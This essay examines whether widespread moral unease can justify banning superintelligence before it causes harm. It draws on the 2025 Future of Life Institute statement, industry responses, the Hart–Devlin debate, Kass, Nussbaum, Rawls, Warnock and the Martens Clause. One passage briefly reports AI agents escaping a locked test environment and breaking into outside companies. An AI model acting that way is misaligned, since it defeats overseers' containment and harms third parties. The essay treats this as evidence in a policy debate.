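# Can widespread moral unease justify banning a frontier AI capability before it does harm?

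## What would it mean to ban an AI capability because people find it wrong?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The open letter calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in".

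TIME reported that more than 700 people had signed by the day of release. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's ally Steve Bannon, an adviser to the Pope and one serving employee of OpenAI. The organisers kept the text to about thirty words so that people who agree on little else could sign it. Tens of thousands more signed later. In March 2023, the same institute had published a letter asking for a six-month pause on more powerful models, but no major company heeded it.

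The demand for public buy-in is unusual. Regulators routinely ask the makers of drugs and aircraft to show that their products are safe, but they don't ask whether the public wants a new kind of aircraft. If scientists came to agree that superintelligence could be built safely but most people still didn't want it, the prohibition would stay, and nobody would have to show that the public's reasons were good. Some people might object because they expected to lose their jobs, or because they distrusted the companies. Others might think it wrong to build something that takes humanity's place. Here, "moral unease" means a widespread sense that something is wrong in that last way, whether or not people can say why or name a victim.

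The signatories don't specify whose buy-in counts, how strong it has to be or who would measure it. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (now dated 2026 on its website), Hardin (2026) quotes the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Aguirre added that the institute had asked, but it had polled only adults in the United States. The organisers of a 2015 summit on editing the genes of human embryos had set a similar condition and left it about as vague.

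A ban of this sort would come before the harm in the sense that superintelligence hasn't yet hurt anyone, though existing AI systems have. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Such incidents are evidence about what a more capable system might do, but they are not the harms the signatories want to prevent.

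### What the law would forbid, and for how long

A capability ban forbids building a system that can do a certain thing, while a use ban forbids using a system for a certain purpose. A country that forbids its army to let software choose whom to shoot can still allow the same vision software to sort parcels, but a ban on superintelligence would also rule out using it for cancer research. A capability ban needs a stronger justification because it takes away harmless uses along with objectionable ones. Its advantage is that the authorities don't have to catch every misuse, which matters most where one misuse would be a catastrophe.

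Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks such a ban would cover far too much. In *Superintelligence*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he debated the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark. Ball argued that a statute would have to define superintelligence, and that any plausible definition would include systems most people would welcome. He asked listeners to imagine an AI that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, codes and reasons about law better than anyone, and speeds up AI research. He expected such a system by roughly 2030, without the dangers Tegmark fears. Some of the mathematical progress has come sooner. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had credited an unreleased model with advances on ten major open mathematical problems.

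The institute's own definitions differ, which gives Ball some support. In the preamble to the statement, superintelligence is AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In Hardin's press release it is AI that outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks, and the organisers' definition in TIME refers to all *useful* tasks. People can sign the statement without resolving these differences, but a company deciding whether to start a training run would need to know which definition the ban used.

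Tegmark answered that the law needn't define superintelligence. Developers of powerful systems would instead have to satisfy independent experts that the harms were acceptably small, much as drug companies do with clinical trials. He said builders of nuclear reactors must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before they start construction. Ball pointed out that this is a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark more or less agreed.

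Under Tegmark's scheme, though, experts weigh harms against benefits, and the public's consent is not a separate requirement. It matters only to the extent that lawmakers must first list what he called "the harms that society is not okay with". So the version that is easier to draft also gives moral unease the least influence.

Prohibitions also differ in duration. A moratorium has an end date or stated conditions for lifting it, and a permanent ban has neither. By that definition, the statement proposes a moratorium. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed it, objected even to that word, writing that the statement was simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). That fairly describes the first condition but leaves out the second.

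Other proposals fall on both sides of the line. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders asked for both kinds of rule in one announcement, a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported. The American public is divided too. In the institute's poll, as reported in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, those who opposed building it now split almost evenly between "never" and "only once it is safe". (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

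The kind of rule that makes sense depends on why people object to the capability. A moratorium suits objections about danger, since research might remove the danger. Research can't resolve the objection that a capability is morally wrong, so a rule based on that objection should last until people change their moral views. One objection in *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* is that no ban is permanent. That seems legally correct, because a later legislature can repeal the law. But if the law has no exit conditions, the burden still falls on whoever wants to repeal it.

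Ball was more willing to tolerate a permanent ban. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* collects the online argument that followed the statement's release. In it, Ball conceded that another writer's analogy with the abolition of slavery made some sense, and said he would have kept silent if the signatories had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how anyone would do the research needed for the proof. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised because he had assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

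### Unease and fear of harm

One way to tell moral unease from fear is to ask whether the objection would remain if the danger were gone. Lethal autonomous weapons, for example, select and attack people without a human decision. Someone who objects because the machines will mistake civilians for soldiers should drop the objection if the machines come to make fewer such mistakes than soldiers do, but someone who thinks no machine should decide to kill a person will still object. Many people presumably hold both views and have never had to separate them.

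If an AI were sentient, meaning that it had experiences of its own such as pain, the most likely victim would be the system itself, and nobody has a reliable way to tell whether it is suffering. Someone could also be uneasy about making a mind in order to own it and switch it off, even if that mind were content. Whether this second worry is about harm depends on one's moral theory. A person who thinks that ownership wrongs any being with a mind will say there is a victim, while a person who counts only suffering will disagree.

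The superintelligence statement mixes moral objections with fears of harm. Its preamble lists concerns about economic obsolescence, disempowerment, "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control", national security and extinction. Extinction is a harm by anybody's standard, but loss of dignity is less clearly one, since people could lose their dignity even if everyone was safe and well fed. Individual signatories mixed their reasons too. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", while the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates humans, grooms children and serves advertisements, which is mostly a complaint about existing products. The tens of thousands of signatures show that many people oppose superintelligence, but not how many would still oppose it if it were safe.

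Another argument for signing fits neither category. *The perpetual technological cage* says its author signed because, without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not everyone would share the gains. This fairness argument requires some risk, though not necessarily a large one, and it explains why someone might want a say even after experts have declared the technology safe.

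### How the companies and other critics answered

Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but didn't expect them to sign the statement. He told O'Brien that he sympathised with them because each felt unable to stop while the others kept going. He wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in. Under this plan, moral feeling would create pressure for a law, whereas the statement itself uses it to justify one.

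The companies mostly answered with other proposals. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* reports that OpenAI had itself warned of "potentially catastrophic" risks from superintelligence and asked for global safeguards, while Microsoft set up a team to build what it calls "humanist superintelligence". Neither company presented this as a reply to the letter. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that Anthropic went further in June 2026 and suggested a globally coordinated, temporary pause or slowdown, because AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight.

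That July, several company heads published plans within a fortnight of each other, and Axios summarised them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body to test models before release. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted mandatory safety testing but did not call for a blanket ban. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta instead argued for making "personal superintelligence" so widely available that no small group could monopolise it.

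More than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories then signed their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked Washington to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They left open whether development should be slowed. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

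In Axios' summary, none of these plans requires public approval. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest: he wanted government to make the decision to slow down, so that it would go through democratic processes. That is much weaker than "strong public buy-in", since elected governments often do things that most voters dislike.

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, moved closer to the statement's concerns. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the proposal, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, laboratories would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up. Altman and Brockman gave reasons similar to those in the institute's preamble, citing "individual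 agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future". But they also think it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

Critics outside the companies were blunter. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* called the ban futile and potentially dangerous. Ball, who made the most developed case, argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it. Under a ban, he argued, some specially approved group would have to build it and would hold a monopoly, perhaps a global one. He also expected established industries to use any such regime against useful technology, for instance by demanding that no model cause job losses.

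Mowshowitz, who signed the letter, replied that there are other options besides a monopoly and a race, and that the letter was meant to make opposition visible before anyone drafted a policy. Tegmark compared the letter to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters were right to demand a ban before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to restrict. Tegmark and Ball both seem right. People could know that child labour was wrong without agreeing on an age limit, but factory inspectors needed one to enforce a ban.

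The two men's deeper disagreement is about timing. Ball prefers to let people use a technology, deal with demonstrated harms through lawsuits, and turn the lessons into standards later. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive," responding to the people's impulses. But he conceded to Tegmark that lawsuits fail when the damage exceeds anything a company could pay. Tegmark's case rests on that point. He said that learning from mistakes worked for fire and cars but stops working when even one mistake is too many. This is a strong argument for acting early, but it depends entirely on the size of the harm, so it wouldn't support someone who objected to a safe superintelligence.

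### A proper ground for law, and a usable one

A ban based on moral feeling raises two separate questions. One is legitimacy, which concerns whether the feeling is a proper ground for law. The other is workability, which depends on whether the feeling is steady and precise enough for legislators to write a law on it and keep that law in force. A feeling can meet one test and fail the other. Disapproval of interracial marriage was steady and widespread in much of the United States for generations, and legislators easily turned it into precise statutes that were workable but unjust. The wish to keep human beings in charge of their future may be an entirely respectable reason for a law and still give the person drafting it no threshold to write down.

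Some people hold that shared moral conviction is enough to make a ban legitimate. The philosophical form of this view is legal moralism, on which the immorality of an act can be a reason to outlaw it even if it harms nobody. In the democratic form, a community may decide what sort of world it wants to live in without having to prove injury. The buy-in condition works this way in practice, because the public's refusal alone would keep the prohibition in place, whatever the scientists concluded.

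A more moderate view is that lawmakers should weigh moral unease against the benefits people would lose under a ban and the freedom of those who want to build the capability. Unease might then justify a ban when the case is otherwise close, but not when the capability could cure a common disease. Others treat unease only as evidence of possible harm, because people sometimes sense that a thing is dangerous before they can explain why. On this view, lawmakers should respond to widespread unease by looking for the harm, perhaps imposing a short moratorium while they look. If they find none, they should not restrict the capability.

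Some would give moral unease no weight at all. They follow John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that the state may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others, and they would add that individual liberty needs protection from the majority's discomfort. They could still support a strict ban on superintelligence if the risk of extinction is real, but they would drop the second condition.

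## Can shared moral feeling justify a law before anyone is harmed?

Followers of Mill would drop the public buy-in condition from the superintelligence statement. Three separate arguments support keeping something like it. Widespread unease may be evidence that a thing is wrong. A shared morality may hold society together, in which case the law can protect that morality as it protects the government. Or citizens may be entitled to set limits on their common future, whether or not their unease is evidence of anything. An objection can defeat one of these arguments without defeating the others.

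All of them have to overcome the harm principle, so its wording matters. In a passage of *On Liberty* (1859) reprinted in Burra's university course reader, *HUL 360* (2018), Mill lets the state deter conduct only if it is "calculated to produce evil to some one else". In Victorian English "calculated" could mean "likely", so the principle permits a law before anyone is harmed if someone probably will be. It forbids compelling people to act a certain way merely because others think it right. So only people who would still want a ban on superintelligence if it were safe have to base their argument on moral feeling.

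### Revulsion as evidence

After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Chicago, wrote the best-known defence of moral feeling as evidence. He argued in *The New Republic* in June 1997 that Congress should ban human cloning. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), a longer law review version, Kass conceded that revulsion "is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them.

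Leon Kass begins his argument by noting that believers and atheists, scientists and humanists, and even Dolly's creator recoiled from human cloning. He then points to acts that horrify people more than they can explain, such as eating human flesh, or incest between a father and a consenting daughter. He argues that nobody doubts the horror because the explanation is incomplete. He infers that general revulsion is prima facie evidence of a violation, and that the burden of argument falls entirely on those who call it timidity or superstition. If they can't meet that burden, he concludes, the law should forbid the practice.

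Kass also gave arguments that don't rely on revulsion. He argued that cloning would be an experiment on a child who couldn't consent to it, that the child would grow up being compared with someone who had the same genes, and that parents would come to see children as products. The argument about experiments is an objection about harm. People can accept or reject all three arguments without feeling revulsion, so the stronger the arguments are, the less the case against cloning depends on that feeling.

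Kass insisted that people were not just reacting to novelty. A friend tested this by asking him to imagine that humans had always reproduced asexually and that someone had now invented sex. Would he have to defend asexual reproduction as the natural way? Kass replied that human life could never have existed without sexual reproduction. That may be true, but it doesn't engage with the thought experiment, which was meant to find out whether he was defending something valuable or only something familiar.

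The fullest reply to Kass is the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies* (2004). She found that most of the horrors he lists injure someone who hasn't consented, so Mill's harm principle could justify banning them without any appeal to disgust. Only the mutilation of a corpse seemed to fall outside that principle, and she thought that case needed more argument. She also pointed out that people have felt revulsion at Jews, mixed-race couples, disabled people in public and the novels of James Joyce. Kass must either call all of that disgust wise, which would be monstrous, or admit that some of it was mistaken. He would then need a way to tell good disgust from bad, and his essay doesn't supply one. Disgust also misses some harms, since racism and greed have done great damage in societies where hardly anyone found them disgusting.

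I think the dilemma defeats the claim that revulsion is *enough*.

 It does less against the weaker claim that revulsion counts for something, since a witness who is sometimes wrong can still be worth hearing.

Some defenders of disgust are not conservatives. The legal theorist William Miller argued that people can't oppose cruelty properly without disgust, and Dan Kahan concluded that progressives should use it too, mainly in judging how vile a murderer is. Nussbaum answered that people can keep their disgust and still base their laws on something else.

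Experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, which she describes, help explain why disgust misleads. Disgust depends on what people believe about where a thing came from, and it persists after the danger is gone. Rozin had people sniff two vials with the same smell of decay, and told them that one held cheese and the other faeces. Those who thought they were smelling cheese usually liked it. People also refused to eat sterilised cockroaches, and many objected even to swallowing one inside a plastic capsule that would pass through them intact, although they would accept a poisonous mushroom once the poison had been removed.

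This complicates the test of imagining that a capability has been made safe and asking who still objects. Those who still object may do so on principle, but people who feel only disgust would still object too.

Other critics question the origins of the feeling. BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* describes a Finnish bioethicist's argument against Kass that disgust is an evolved response with no place in public policy. An evolved origin alone doesn't discredit a response, since evolution also shaped eyesight and probably the sense of fairness. But an evolved reaction is untrustworthy when people apply it outside the conditions that shaped it. Disgust presumably kept our ancestors away from infection. Rejecting safe food meant losing a meal, while eating contaminated food could kill them, so it was safer to be disgusted too often. None of those ancestors met an artificial mind, and people's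 feelings about one now may owe much to a century of stories about murderous robots.

Still, the case against disgust applies only in part to AI. Nussbaum accepts indignation as a basis for law, because it responds to wrongful damage and rests on reasons that people can share. Disgust, on her account, expresses a wish not to be an animal, and people project it onto groups they want to keep down. In *Discussing Disgust*, an interview with Reason, she called disgust and shame "inherently hierarchical". But a language model has no body to recoil from, and AI companies are not a persecuted minority. Unease about superintelligence seems closer to dread or indignation than to disgust. A sentient AI would be an exception, since people could easily feel the same revulsion at a new kind of mind that they have felt toward the groups she describes.

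Kass later put the claim more modestly. In an interview reposted in The Aquila Report's *Leon Kass*, he described repugnance as a wake-up call containing a "germ of insight". His position there is close to the view that unease should only prompt lawmakers to look for a harm.

### How much a million people add

Kass gave weight to the number and variety of people who felt as he did. Their agreement strengthens the evidence, but by less than the same number of independent judgments would, because people's errors have common causes.

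Suppose that each of N people judges how wrong something is, and that each judgment misses the truth by a random error with variance s². If the errors are independent, the average of the N judgments has variance s²/N, which shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. If any two errors have correlation r, the variance of the average is s²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. Setting this equal to s²/n and solving for n gives the number of independent judgments that would be just as informative:

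n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

At r = 0.2, ten people count as about 3.6 independent judges, and a hundred people count as about 4.8. A million people, or the whole world's population, count as almost exactly five, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1/r.

Five independent witnesses still provide some evidence. Suppose people feel uneasy about 60% of the things that are wrong and 40% of the things that aren't. One person's unease then multiplies the odds of wrongness by 1.5, and the unease of five independent people multiplies them by about 7.6. Someone who first thought a capability had a 10% chance of being wrong should raise that to about 46%. (The formula concerns averages, so applying it to odds gives only a rough guide.) That is a large increase and a good reason to investigate, but 46% is far from the near-certainty that a million independent witnesses would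 give.

The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the real dispute is over r, which measures how strongly people's *mistakes* are correlated. If people recoil because they share an instinct or have watched the same films, r is high. But their agreement is no sign of correlated error if they all perceive the same real wrong, as Kass believed they did with cloning. Surveying more people of the same sort can't show which explanation is right.

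Adding people from a different society can make moral agreement stronger evidence. If errors had a correlation of 0.2 within each of two societies but were unrelated between them, the two together would be worth ten independent judges instead of five. One small and distant country could therefore add more than another hundred million Americans. The same reasoning gives some weight to the unusual mix of signatories on the superintelligence statement. When Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton agree, a shared political bias is an unlikely explanation. However, the signatories aren't a random sample, since the organisers wrote the text to attract such pairs.

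### Morality as social cement

Patrick Devlin, an English judge, defended laws against immorality without claiming that popular feeling is accurate. Two years before he spoke, a government committee under John Wolfenden had recommended that Parliament decriminalise private homosexual acts between consenting adults. The committee reasoned that some private immorality is "not the law's business". Devlin had favoured reform when he gave evidence to the committee, according to The New York Review of Books, but he later rejected its reasoning.

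Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, starts from the premise that people form a society only if they share ideas about good and evil. He argues that a society therefore needs a recognised morality as much as it needs a recognised government. Since the state may suppress treason in order to survive, he concludes that it may also suppress vice, with no theoretical limit on how far it goes. In his example, one man who gets drunk at home every night is nobody else's concern, but it would become society's concern if half the population did the same.

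Devlin also pointed out that under existing law, killing a man who asks to die is still murder. He thought the only possible explanation was that the law protects the sanctity of life as a principle, and not just the person who dies.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), part of which Burra also reprints. Hart distinguished the "positive morality" a society actually accepts from the "critical morality" by which anyone can judge that society's practices. Widespread condemnation of something is evidence only of a society's positive morality. Some societies punished friendship between black and white people with full popular support, but that support did not settle whether they were right to do so.

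Hart accepted that no society could last without rules against violence, theft and fraud, but he denied that it needed to enforce the rest of its morality. He complained that Devlin offered no evidence apart from a vague reference to history. People who break sexual conventions aren't generally hostile to society in other ways. Hart thought Devlin seemed to escape the need for evidence only by treating a society as identical with its morality at a given moment, which would make any moral change the society's death. Hart compared such changes to a peaceful amendment of the constitution. The law against killing by consent might simply be protecting people from their own bad decisions.

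Nussbaum later added that citizens need some shared morality but can find it in their basic political values, which include respect for one another's liberty. Hart raised the possibility that some societies don't deserve to survive, since the collapse of a society that exists mainly to persecute a minority might be an improvement.

To apply Devlin's premise to superintelligence, somebody would have to show that building it, or merely allowing companies to try, would destroy the common beliefs that let people live together. That could happen, for instance, if nobody could tell any longer who was responsible for public decisions. But a society falling apart is a harm, and Mill's followers would accept good evidence that it would happen as a reason for a ban. Without that evidence, the analogy with treason doesn't help justify one.

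Devlin's practical rules are also stricter than his reputation suggests. His standard is what any twelve people, drawn at random, would agree on unanimously after discussion, and a majority's dislike is "not nearly enough". Disgust counts only if it is "deeply felt and not manufactured", and society must also judge, calmly, that the practice is injurious. On any new moral question, "the law should be slow to act", because the indignation may fade within a generation and leave the law without support, while repeal would look like moral surrender. Superintelligence is a very new question, so a legislator who followed Devlin's advice would have to wait for opinion to settle rather than ban it before it exists.

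Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, rejected the idea that the strength of jurors' feelings could show what a community's morality is. The book chapter posted as *objectivity in law and morality* (2014) traces his later work on moral truth back to this dispute. Dworkin agreed that a community's morality matters to its laws, but he thought a person holds a *moral* position only if they can give the right sort of reasons and apply them consistently. Those reasons can't be prejudice against a group, a bare report that something "makes me sick", a repetition of what everybody says, or a factual belief that the person would never accept on such thin evidence elsewhere. He thought legislators should ignore convictions that fail these tests, however many voters hold them.

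The claim that a person must be able to answer for every deliberate killing is a reason to object to killer robots, not just a reaction like finding them creepy. We can check whether someone who makes this claim also applies it to landmines and to drone strikes based on bad intelligence. Devlin would have said that this asks too much, since he believed moral judgments rest on common feeling rather than argument. He was partly right, because people can't give a further reason for every moral belief, and few could say why cruelty is wrong. But most people who can't explain why cruelty is wrong still condemn it consistently, so even they could pass the consistency part of Dworkin's test.

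The debate between Hart and Devlin didn't end in the 1960s. Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, recalls that criminal law theorists of that time thought Hart had won outright, yet well over half the contributors to a 2013 anniversary issue preferred Devlin. Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald) had already sided with Devlin in *Devlin Was Right* (1999). Murphy (1999), responding to Dworkin in *Moral reasons and the limitation of liberty*, was dismayed to find himself agreeing and admitted to a growing sympathy for Devlin's attack on Mill.

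The revival doesn't depend on Devlin's claim about social collapse. Feinberg (1987), in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, expected most readers to find that claim indefensible, but he took seriously Devlin's argument that liberals can't explain existing law. Judges punish a killer who acted from greed more severely than one who acted from mercy, although the victim dies in both cases. On this argument, if wickedness can affect the sentence, it can also be a reason to make something a crime.

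Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, answered that an institution's purpose differs from the rules for running it fairly. Football exists for exercise and entertainment, but referees still treat a deliberate foul as worse than an accidental one. Courts can weigh blame in the same way even if the criminal law exists only to prevent harm and offence. That seems right, so current sentencing practice does not support banning something harmless.

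### Whose future is it?

These objections don't defeat a simpler claim, that a majority may defend the moral environment it wants to live in. The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis* separates this claim from the prediction that society would collapse. Under the simpler claim, voters have to show only that the decision is theirs to make, not that their unease detects anything or that society would fall apart.

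The case for acting on shared moral feeling is fairly strong for superintelligence. People who dislike gambling can stay out of casinos, but nobody could avoid living with superintelligence. When a choice binds everyone and each person has an equal claim to make it, a vote is fairer than leaving the choice to whichever company builds the technology first. Councils already refuse permission for towers beside cathedrals without proof that anyone would be injured. A later parliament can also repeal a ban, but it may not be able to undo what a company has built.

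It is hard to say which decisions are collective. Devlin himself observed that nine men out of ten may disapprove of what the tenth is doing and still say that it's none of their business. Voters who banned interracial marriage could have claimed that they, too, were defending an environment they couldn't opt out of, though the marriages affected them only through the knowledge that other people were married. Superintelligence, even a safe one, would change who does the work and who makes the decisions, including for people who never used it. Those effects make it a public matter in a way that a stranger's marriage isn't. But if the argument is that everyone will be affected, a majority in one country has no special right to decide, either to stop the project or to go ahead.

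John Rawls set a further condition, which he called public reason, in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that because laws are coercive and citizens of a free society hold incompatible religions and philosophies, they owe one another reasons that people of other faiths could reasonably accept on constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. "Only God may create minds" fails this test as a ground for law because it asks atheists to submit to a theology, while "People must be able to remove those who govern them" passes. Believers may argue from their faith in public so long as they supply public reasons in due course. Nussbaum made the same demand of Kass, whose trust in repugnance seemed to her to need a religious justification that he never put in terms others could accept.

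Moral unease can't count as a public reason until someone puts it into words. This condition is hard for unease to meet, and some citizens will think it favours articulate people.

Rawls limited this demand, however. He thought many ordinary laws, including those on property, pollution and the protection of wilderness, don't touch the essentials, and citizens may vote on them according to their wider values. They may, for example, protect a forest because they find it sacred. A ban on superintelligence could resemble a forest law or a restriction on basic liberty, depending on what it forbids. Refusing a company permission to train a system seems closer to a forest law, while stopping a scientist from publishing a theorem would interfere with freedom of thought and speech.

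The philosopher Mary Warnock had to turn disagreement of this kind into a law when she chaired the British inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology, which reported in 1984, six years after the first baby conceived outside the body was born. Her committee found that people disagreed deeply about embryos but generally wanted some principles to govern the new techniques. It wrote that there must be "some barriers that are not to be crossed". Warnock held that moral questions involve strong feelings about an activity itself as well as a calculation of its consequences, and that a society with no limits in matters of birth and death would have no moral scruples.

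The committee recommended a fourteen-day limit on keeping human embryos alive for research, and Parliament adopted it in 1990. The primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, appears at about that stage, and after it an embryo can normally no longer split into twins. This biology made the limit defensible but didn't prove that keeping an embryo alive until day fifteen was wrong. Warnock valued a limit set in days because everyone could count them.

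Her argument that people need a barrier doesn't establish where to put it, and a strict licensing rule might meet that need as well as the total ban some campaigners want. Her own barrier was a compromise that allowed research on embryos up to the limit, over the objections of members who wanted no embryo research. But she does answer the complaint that a line is worthless unless someone can prove it marks the exact point where wrong begins, a test that speed limits would also fail.

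### Offence, and what a company is owed

Feinberg went further than Mill by counting serious offence to others, as well as harm, as a legitimate reason for criminal law. In *Offense to Others* (1985), he argued that legislators should consider how intense and lasting the offence is, how many people would feel it and how easily they could avoid it, and weigh these against the value of the conduct and the freedom of the people engaged in it. A stench that drifts into neighbours' houses can justify a law on this view, but merely knowing that someone is doing something repellent in private can't, because the people upset by it have not themselves been wronged.

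Hardly anyone encounters a training run, so unease about a frontier model before its release comes mostly from knowing that it exists. The offence principle therefore gives no ground for a pre-emptive ban. Once people can't avoid a system, the principle might support a rule against a particular use of it, such as advertisements in which the dead appear to speak.

Almost every example in the debate between Hart and Devlin concerns private life, and the strongest arguments for liberty depend on that. Hart stressed that laws against sexual conduct cause a special misery because they make people suppress impulses that return every day. A corporation developing frontier AI has no such impulses and no home for the police to invade, and its project is meant to change other people's lives. Devlin allowed for this difference. He wanted the greatest possible tolerance in matters of conscience but thought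 regulatory law worked on the opposite principle, with individual choice giving way to "the convenience of the many".

How much justification a ban needs also depends on its form. Feinberg described criminal law as a moral machine that stamps a stigma on the people it convicts. Refusing a licence carries no such stigma, so a government should need less justification to refuse a laboratory a licence than to imprison its engineers.

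A ban on an AI capability would still need a reason, because the company isn't the only party that loses. Mill objected to restrictions on the sale of drugs mainly on behalf of the buyers. Hart thought he took this too far, but Mill's concern for people other than the seller applies to AI too. A ban also restricts researchers who want to understand the capability and patients it might have cured. The fact that a corporation would have sold them the product doesn't weaken their claims.

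## Can the public conscience make a weapon unlawful?

The Martens Clause has given moral feeling a place in the law of war since 1899, and diplomats have copied it into most of the main treaties. It protects people in situations that no specific rule covers, and it names public conscience as one basis of that protection. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have relied on it heavily. If they read it correctly, widespread moral unease could make a weapon unlawful before any army had used it.

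The clause was written to break a deadlock over military occupation, not weapons. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the great powers wanted a treaty on what an occupying army may do, while smaller countries thought the proposed rules gave civilians too little protection. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed a sentence for the preamble saying that, until governments had a more complete code, people would keep the protection of international law as it resulted from the usages of "civilized nations", "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience". A civilian who took up arms against an invader could then at least argue that some law protected him. Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018) quotes the legal scholar Rotem Giladi, who thinks Martens was serving an expanding Russian empire under cover of humanitarian rhetoric.

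The modern wording comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Under it, civilians and fighters not covered by a treaty are still protected by principles of international law derived from "established custom", "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". According to a commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the drafters wanted to stop governments from assuming that whatever a treaty doesn't forbid is allowed, and to keep the principles applicable as technology changed.

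### Narrow and broad readings

Lawyers disagree about what humanity and conscience add to customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. On the narrow reading, the clause is only a reminder that customary law still binds states where there is no treaty rule. Rob Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, observed in a 2017 post on an ICRC blog that powerful states have usually preferred this reading.

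The narrow reading makes the clause almost useless for a pre-emptive ban. States can hardly have a settled practice of refusing to use a weapon that doesn't exist yet. General customary rules, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, would still apply, but they would apply whether or not anyone found the weapon repugnant.

On the broad reading, humanity and conscience are themselves sources of law, so a weapon that offends either is unlawful even if no treaty or custom prohibits it. Human rights organisations tend to take this position, as do some scholars. The ICRC took a similar view in a 2006 guide for governments that review new weapons, although in 2018 it acknowledged a debate over whether the clause is a binding legal test or an ethical guideline.

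Human Rights Watch supports the broad reading by citing a standard rule of interpretation that every term in a legal text should have some meaning. If humanity and conscience are only parts of custom, the drafters didn't need to mention them. This is a good argument against the narrow reading, but it doesn't establish the broad one, because the words could have some legal effect without creating law on their own. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese thought that when a rule has two plausible interpretations, a court should choose the one that fits better with humanity and public conscience. Theodor Meron, a leading scholar of the law of war, wrote in 2000 that the two principles couldn't outlaw a weapon by themselves except in extreme cases.

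### What judges have done with it

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, had its best chance to settle this in 1996. The General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. No treaty banned them everywhere, so this looked like just the kind of gap the clause was meant to fill.

Britain told the Court that the absence of a treaty ban didn't prove nuclear weapons lawful, but that the clause didn't make them unlawful either. Anyone who thought them illegal had to "point to a rule of customary international law" against them. Russia argued that the clause had lost its purpose once the treaties of 1949 and 1977 supplied the fuller code that the Hague delegates had been waiting for. Cassese, reviewing the submissions afterwards, thought most of the states that appeared had instead treated the clause, at least implicitly,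 as a source of new law.

The Court rejected Russia's argument. In its advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, it held that the clause had proved effective in dealing with rapid changes in military technology and that its "continuing existence and applicability is not to be doubted". But the judges used the clause only to confirm that existing humanitarian law covers nuclear weapons. They found that using such weapons would "generally" violate that law, but couldn't say whether it would in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. They split seven to seven on this conclusion, which the president's casting vote decided.

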